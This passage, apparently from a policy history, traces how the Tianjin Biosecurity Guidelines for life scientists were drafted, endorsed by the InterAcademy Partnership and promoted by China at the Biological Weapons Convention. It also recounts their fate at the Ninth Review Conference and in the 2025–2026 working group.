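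The loss matters less for consent than for the committees, because medical ethics already has detailed rules on consent, such as the Declaration of Helsinki, and consent has little to do with preventing weapons. An independent committee is one of the few practical ways to catch a risky project before it starts. Small institutes may be unable to staff a committee, which is a reason to leave the form of oversight open, but larger ones can now claim to follow the Guidelines with a much weaker arrangement. The English of Guideline 4 has "welfare" where the Chinese has 权利, "rights", so the idea of research subjects' rights survives for Chinese readers.

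In the 2016 article on international work, China and Pakistan wanted scientists to explore ways of sharing the achievements of biology "within the framework of United Nations". In 2018 they dropped the reference to the United Nations but kept the sharing of achievements. Guideline 10 still supports collaboration in peaceful research, but it asks scientists to share best practice in biosecurity rather than the achievements of biology. It also encourages them to offer expertise and assistance against biological threats.

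The earlier wording, which asked for scientific results to be shared, could have drawn the Guidelines into an old dispute over Article X of the BWC. That article commits states to cooperate in the peaceful uses of biology, and Xue Yang accuses developed countries of using non-proliferation as an excuse to do little to fulfil it. Sharing safety practice is easier for everyone to accept, but it offers less to countries that want access to the technology.

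Xue Yang's 2024 summary of the ten Guidelines obscures many of these changes by mixing phrases from the final text with 2016 wording that the drafters had dropped, including informed consent and privacy, the UN framework, and the 审核制度 for publications. Under the seventh heading, it restores the duty to restrict or prohibit the spread of results open to abuse. Xue Yang may have reused the older Chinese text for convenience. But Xue Yang also signed the 2022 article promoting the Guidelines, so Chinese readers have good reason to trust the summary and will think the Guidelines are stricter than the version the IAP endorsed.

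### Objections to a voluntary code

Participants at a panel in Beijing in October 2018 raised some of the main doubts about such codes, with people who were promoting one present. The speakers included Weiwen Zhang and Xue Yang. Participants conceded that a code would not affect those who set out to make weapons, and noted that technology often moves faster than rules and that countries would apply a code only as far as their capabilities allowed, according to *Establishing an International Code of Conduct for Biological Scientists* (2018), a record of the event by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

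Defenders of voluntary codes hope to reach the much larger number of scientists who mean no harm but might publish a dangerous method or train the wrong person without thinking about it. Nobody expects a determined wrongdoer to obey such a code, but it could help indirectly if it led colleagues to speak up. On reporting, the Tianjin Guidelines are weaker than the texts that inspired them. Under the IAP's 2005 statement, scientists should raise violations of the BWC with the authorities, and under the Hague Guidelines, chemists should report misuse. The Tianjin Guidelines contain no duty to report anything. Neither did the 2016 code, but it included a call for the academic community to denounce misconduct publicly, which the 2021 drafters dropped.

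On the pace of technology, Xue, Shang and Zhang reply that a code is "soft law", meaning norms that work without the force of the state. Its drafters can change it more easily than a legislature can change a statute, and it can fill the gap until binding rules arrive. The Guidelines also name no technique, whereas the 2016 introduction singled out gene editing and synthetic biology. A text this general will not go out of date quickly, but it gives a scientist little help in judging a new method. Wang and colleagues hope that the Guidelines will be a "living instrument", but the drafters set no date for a revision and made nobody responsible for one.

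Xue, Shang and Zhang acknowledge "little empirical evidence" that codes in the life sciences improve what scientists do. They also cite researchers who studied the Dutch code for scientific practice and feared that such documents could reduce moral awareness to compliance. In reply, they point to findings by the US government's biosecurity advisers and others that codes improve scientists' understanding of the risks, and that writing a code educates those who take part. These effects are worth having, but they don't show that anyone ran a laboratory differently or withheld a dangerous result.

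Their main answer is to add levels. States would agree on ideals in Geneva, each country would turn these into guidance, and research institutions would write enforceable rules for their own staff. Funders could help, much as the US National Institutes of Health requires the trainees it supports to take instruction in responsible research. Gronvall and colleagues likewise present the Guidelines as "baseline ethical principles" on which others can build. On this view, the 2021 text is deliberately vague, and local codes should supply the missing detail.

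In April 2016 the American Chemical Society brought 30 scientists from 18 countries to Kuala Lumpur, where they used the Hague Guidelines to write a Global Chemists' Code of Ethics. Kabrena Rodda, one of the organisers, told the OPCW that the new code kept the guidelines' flexibility, so that countries could adapt it to their own circumstances. The meeting is a partial precedent because it showed that a general text can lead to another code within a year, but not that laboratories then adopted enforceable rules.

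Biologists have a less encouraging precedent. According to Dando and colleagues, the IAP's 2005 statement and the Dutch code of 2007 did not lead to codes on any large scale, almost certainly because engaging scientists in writing and applying them takes enormous effort. The Guidelines depend on the same effort, and their wording does not reduce it.

Local adaptation can also change what a code requires. Xue Yang suggests that China expand Guideline 2 into a list of the laws and standards its scientists must know, including the Declaration of Helsinki, which would restore informed consent. A government could also write the 2016 ban on risky publications into its national code and still say it had adopted the Guidelines.

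## Endorsement, publication and the approach to governments, July 2021 onward

### The academies' endorsement

The IAP endorsed the Guidelines on 7 July 2021, six weeks after the second workshop. By the InterAcademy Partnership's account, members of its Statements Governance Committee reviewed the text before the Steering Committee signed it off. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Certificate of Endorsement* (2021) bears six signatures, from the two co-chairs of each of the network's three branches:

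- Krishan Lal and Cherry Murray for science
- Richard Catlow and Masresha Fetene for policy
- Depei Liu and Margaret Hamburg for health

Catlow and Liu were also the IAP's two presidents.

The IAP put the text and the certificate on its website on 8 July, the date Bugos gives for the endorsement. It also offers the Guidelines in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. Together with English, these were the official languages of the preparations for the Ninth Review Conference, where the IAP said the text would go next. The partners do not mention a launch event that month. The first public event on record took place in Geneva on 2 September, with a Chinese ambassador as the main speaker.

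The endorsement carries less weight than the size of the IAP's network suggests, because the IAP had helped to write the text. The Statements Governance Committee may have reviewed the text independently, but the IAP does not name the reviewers or report any changes they requested.

The individual academies probably had no vote. The IAP does not mention polling them, and its announcement addresses them as recipients, encouraging them to spread the Guidelines and incorporate them into national and institutional codes. The science academies of more than 60 countries backed the network's 2005 statement, whereas in 2021 six officers signed on behalf of more than 140 members.

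Later descriptions tend to obscure this. According to Tianjin University, the IAP's coordinator, Peter McGrath, said in November 2022 that "more than 150 national institutions" supported the Guidelines. That figure is close to the IAP's whole membership, so it most likely counts every academy in the network, whether or not it had decided to support them. Xue Yang, the Tianjin law professor, writes that the IAP's secretariat approved the Guidelines and brought them into effect (批准生效), as if they were a regulation, but they had no legal force. The endorsement did commit the network's leaders to promoting the text, and it gave China something better to show other governments than a Chinese draft.

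### China presents the text, the United States praises the academies

China and Pakistan submitted the Guidelines to the BWC on 23 August 2021, as a working paper for the MX2 meeting that September. China and Pakistan declared that they "fully subscribe" to the text, invited every other member state to co-sponsor the paper, and made two requests to the Ninth Review Conference:

- It should endorse the Guidelines and encourage everyone concerned to spread them and voluntarily build elements of them into their own rules.
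- It should have the meetings that followed exchange experience of spreading the Guidelines, and report the results to the Tenth Review Conference.

The first request would have given the text the standing the 2016 model code never had. The second was less prominent but perhaps more useful, because it would have kept the subject on the agenda for about five years and given states a reason to check whether anyone was using the Guidelines.

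Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, presented the text in Geneva on 2 September. Bugos writes that he presented it at MX2, but *China proposes global code of conduct on biosecurity*, a South China Morning Post report by Wang, describes a symposium held under the convention. Li may have spoken at both. Four days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Wang Wenbin told reporters that China had submitted the Guidelines for endorsement and cited them as proof that countries could find solutions to global problems.

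On 23 September, Zhang Jun, China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations, sent the text to the Secretary-General "upon instructions from my Government". Zhang asked the UN to circulate it as a General Assembly document under three agenda items, on technology for sustainable development, on disarmament and on the BWC. Circulation made the text available to every UN member but did not require the Assembly to vote on or approve it.

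China described the Guidelines' origins differently in different places, and each description was accurate but incomplete. In the letter, Zhang credited Tianjin University and the Johns Hopkins center but mentioned neither Pakistan nor the 2016 model code, so a delegate in New York would have taken the Guidelines for a project of two universities. This description made the text easier for other governments to accept. The state broadcaster CGTN (2021) gave China the credit, tracing the Guidelines to a joint Chinese–Pakistani initiative and reporting that experts at the symposium had praised China's part in writing international rules.

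On 17 September the US State Department told *Arms Control Today*, the magazine for which Bugos was writing, that the IAP's endorsement was "an excellent first step" towards getting scientific institutions to build the Guidelines, and the convention itself, into their own codes "as appropriate". The department had supported the drafting, so it was unlikely to disown the result, but it did not comment on China's introduction of the text at the BWC or say whether states should endorse it. It may have objected to China taking ownership of the text, or it may not have settled its position for a conference that was still a long way off.

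Relations between China and the United States were bad because of the dispute over the origins of COVID-19. On 27 August, US intelligence agencies published a summary of their findings. They judged that the virus was not developed as a biological weapon, but remained divided over whether the pandemic began with an infected animal or a laboratory incident. The headline of Wang's report mentioned both the Guidelines and the "lab leak" row. The dispute gave China a reason to want to be seen leading on biosecurity and American officials a reason to withhold praise. It does not explain the proposal itself, since China had been asking for a code since 2015 and the working paper predated the intelligence summary by four days.

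### The campaign of 2022

Because of the pandemic, member states postponed the Review Conference from November 2021 to August 2022, and then to 28 November 2022, which gave the Guidelines' supporters an extra year. In April 2022, while delegates were in Geneva to prepare for the conference, China and Pakistan resubmitted their paper with the same two requests. Brazil had joined them as a co-sponsor, the only country to do so in the more than seven months since the invitation to all member states.

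Gigi Gronvall, who had led the Johns Hopkins team, addressed the same meeting on 4 April. In *Statement on behalf of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*, Gronvall (2022) urged states to "welcome" the Guidelines and consider how to make them better known. In a diplomatic text, "welcome" is weaker than "endorse", since states can welcome a document without adopting its contents. Gronvall also announced a 6 April side event hosted by the IAP and China's foreign ministry.

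By the autumn the American authors were using the stronger word and calling on the BWC to endorse the Guidelines. Gronvall and colleagues made the case in their joint article in *Trends in Microbiology*, mainly by comparing the Guidelines with the Hague Ethical Guidelines for chemists. Major chemical societies had taken up the Hague guidelines and used them in professional training, which they attributed partly to the OPCW's support. They argued that biologists need the same support from the BWC, its member states and its secretariat. They declared no interests, although the article makes plain that their own institutions had written the text they were recommending.

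The comparison with the Hague Guidelines is reasonable but overstates what endorsement could have achieved. The OPCW commissioned the Hague Guidelines and had the staff to promote them afterwards. A sentence of endorsement from a BWC Review Conference would have given the Tianjin text some authority, but no staff to promote it. The BWC's secretariat was so small that adding one post for five years was among the decisions of the 2022 conference.

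China's foreign ministry sponsored another side event on 29 November, the second day of the conference. Tianjin University reported that more than 80 officials took part and that representatives of Pakistan, Brazil, Russia, the Philippines and Cuba spoke in favour of endorsement. It named no supporter from North America or Western Europe. It also quoted Daniel Feakes, the head of the secretariat, as saying that the BWC process had "highly endorsed" the Guidelines. China was holding the event because no BWC meeting had endorsed them, so Feakes may have meant that delegates had spoken well of them.

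### Whether China asked for a binding measure

China's last submission before the conference was working paper 61, dated 28 September 2022. Xue Yang writes that China used it to ask for the convention to approve the Guidelines as a legally binding measure (具有法律约束力的公约措施). If so, China had abandoned the voluntary approach within six months and asked states to turn ten general principles for scientists into treaty obligations.

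Working paper 61 is very unlikely to have asked for the binding measure that Xue Yang attributes to it. The August 2021 and April 2022 papers both asked states to encourage people to use the Guidelines "voluntarily". The other requests Xue Yang lists, on incorporating the Guidelines and reporting to the Tenth Review Conference, closely match those in the earlier papers, and the binding measure appears where those papers have "endorse". At the side event two months after working paper 61, Li Song was still encouraging voluntary adoption. Later in the same article, Xue Yang also writes that the Guidelines rely on voluntary adoption and carry no compulsion of any kind.

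The phrase probably reflects a loose idea of what a Review Conference does, since Xue Yang seems to treat the conference's endorsement as if it would make a text binding. Elsewhere in the article, Xue Yang describes some 20 years of BWC work on codes as an effort to get the conference to approve a legally binding one, although the states involved had mostly discussed voluntary codes. China and Pakistan asked for a political endorsement of a voluntary text, unless they changed their request between April and September and then spoke as if they had not.

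### What the Ninth Review Conference decided

The BWC conference did not endorse the Guidelines. Its decisions, recorded in the *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022), do not mention them or codes of conduct in general. It did not grant the second request either, so no later meeting had instructions to collect experience of using the text.

A Review Conference normally goes through the treaty article by article and records what states agree on in a declaration, where a sentence about codes would have fitted. In 2022 the review took 11 committee meetings and ended without consensus. CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) records that on the last day, 16 December, the president, Leonardo Bencini of Italy, announced that the whole declaration had been dropped. Richard Guthrie, the analyst who writes these reports, calls the method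 "consensus by deletion" in CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023). The delegates had therefore not singled out the Guidelines for rejection. The president's facilitator for science and technology, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, was sympathetic and had suggested naming the code after Tianjin in 2018, but he could not have kept a sentence about codes once the whole text was dropped.

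After three weeks of what Mackby and Katakam (2023), in *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*, describe as intense debate and late-night meetings, the delegates could agree only to keep talking, through a new working group to strengthen the convention. The group, which works by consensus like the conference, has seven topics, including scientific developments and national implementation, either of which could cover a code.

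Xue Yang's 2024 history emphasises that the Guidelines formally entered the BWC's proceedings as a working paper for all 185 member states to consider, though the same is true of any paper that a member state submits. The history does not mention that the conference left the Guidelines out.

### Use outside the treaty

The World Health Organization (WHO) has given the Guidelines their most prominent mention outside the BWC. In May 2022 it published a summary of its consultations on managing the risks of biological research. A passage in the summary, which the InterAcademy Partnership quotes, describes attempts to set out "high-level principles" that could help people write or amend codes, and gives the Tianjin text as the most recent. Xue Yang treats this kind of reference as a certification, writing that the WHO's *Global Guidance Framework* recognised the Guidelines as high-level principles,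 but in the May document "high-level" only means general.

McGrath and Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins center, who had both helped to write the Guidelines, were among the rapporteurs for the WHO document. Its mention of the Guidelines was therefore not entirely independent, and is weaker evidence of outside interest than it looks. The two may have had no part in writing that passage, though, and the WHO could reasonably have cited a new text on its subject anyway.

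There is even less evidence that the Guidelines have been used in practice. Gronvall and colleagues report that the IAP and the International Union of Biochemistry and Molecular Biology sent the Guidelines to their members, and that the research teams had spoken about them at conferences. Xue Yang adds that they are part of China's Global Security Initiative, a foreign policy programme whose concept paper appeared in February 2023. Neither account names a university, funder, journal or company that rewrote its rules because of the Guidelines, though some may have done so without announcing it. The exchange of experience that China and Pakistan requested in 2021 would have been the obvious way to find out whether any had.

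Sending a text through academies and learned societies also has limits. In *Rethinking science diplomacy and global biosecurity*, Namdeo and Zhang (2024) argue that unofficial diplomacy has become an important way of spreading norms among life scientists. But they also point out that more and more biological work happens outside conventional institutions, such as the gene therapy trials that grassroots groups have run since 2017 in defiance of regulators' warnings. The Guidelines define "scientists" broadly enough to include such people, but a letter from a national academy is unlikely to reach them.

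### The working group, 2025–2026

The Guidelines came back to the BWC through the new working group. In October 2025 its chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, circulated the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). In one paragraph of the draft, member states would "welcome" the Guidelines as "one of the useful models for voluntary use". Gronvall had proposed the word "welcome" in 2022, and the draft added a qualification that put the Guidelines on a level with other codes. The preceding paragraph of the draft would encourage states to promote voluntary codes generally.

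The group had hoped to finish by the end of 2025 and failed to, so it continued into 2026. By August the wording on the Guidelines had become weaker and the disagreement more open. On 17 August, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), four delegations took these positions:

| Delegation | Position on the sentence about the Guidelines |
|---|---|
| United States | Delete it |
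| Iran | "Take note" of the Guidelines |
| China | "Acknowledge" them, and nothing weaker |
| Russia | Opposed to the American position |

China pointed out that it had already moved to a weaker word than "endorse". Acknowledging a document means little more than recognising that it exists, so by then China was defending a mention of the Guidelines more than any judgement on their merits.

The American position is a striking change for a government that had supported the drafting and praised the academies' endorsement. Guthrie does not report a reason. The change may have to do with China, since the Guidelines are named after a Chinese city. But the US delegation also resisted other parts of the draft in 2026, including language on outside donors and on the balance of regions and sexes among scientific advisers, as Guthrie reports there and in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working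 Group* (2026), so the deletion could be part of a broader hardening of policy. It does not strictly contradict the State Department's 2021 statement, which contained nothing in favour of endorsement by states.

Guthrie records no agreement on the sentence during the rest of that week, although by the end of August delegations had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the whole draft. The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Any agreement there is provisional until the group adopts the entire report, which then goes to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. That conference is the treaty members' first regular opportunity to give the Guidelines even the weakest form of recognition, 12 years after China first proposed a code.
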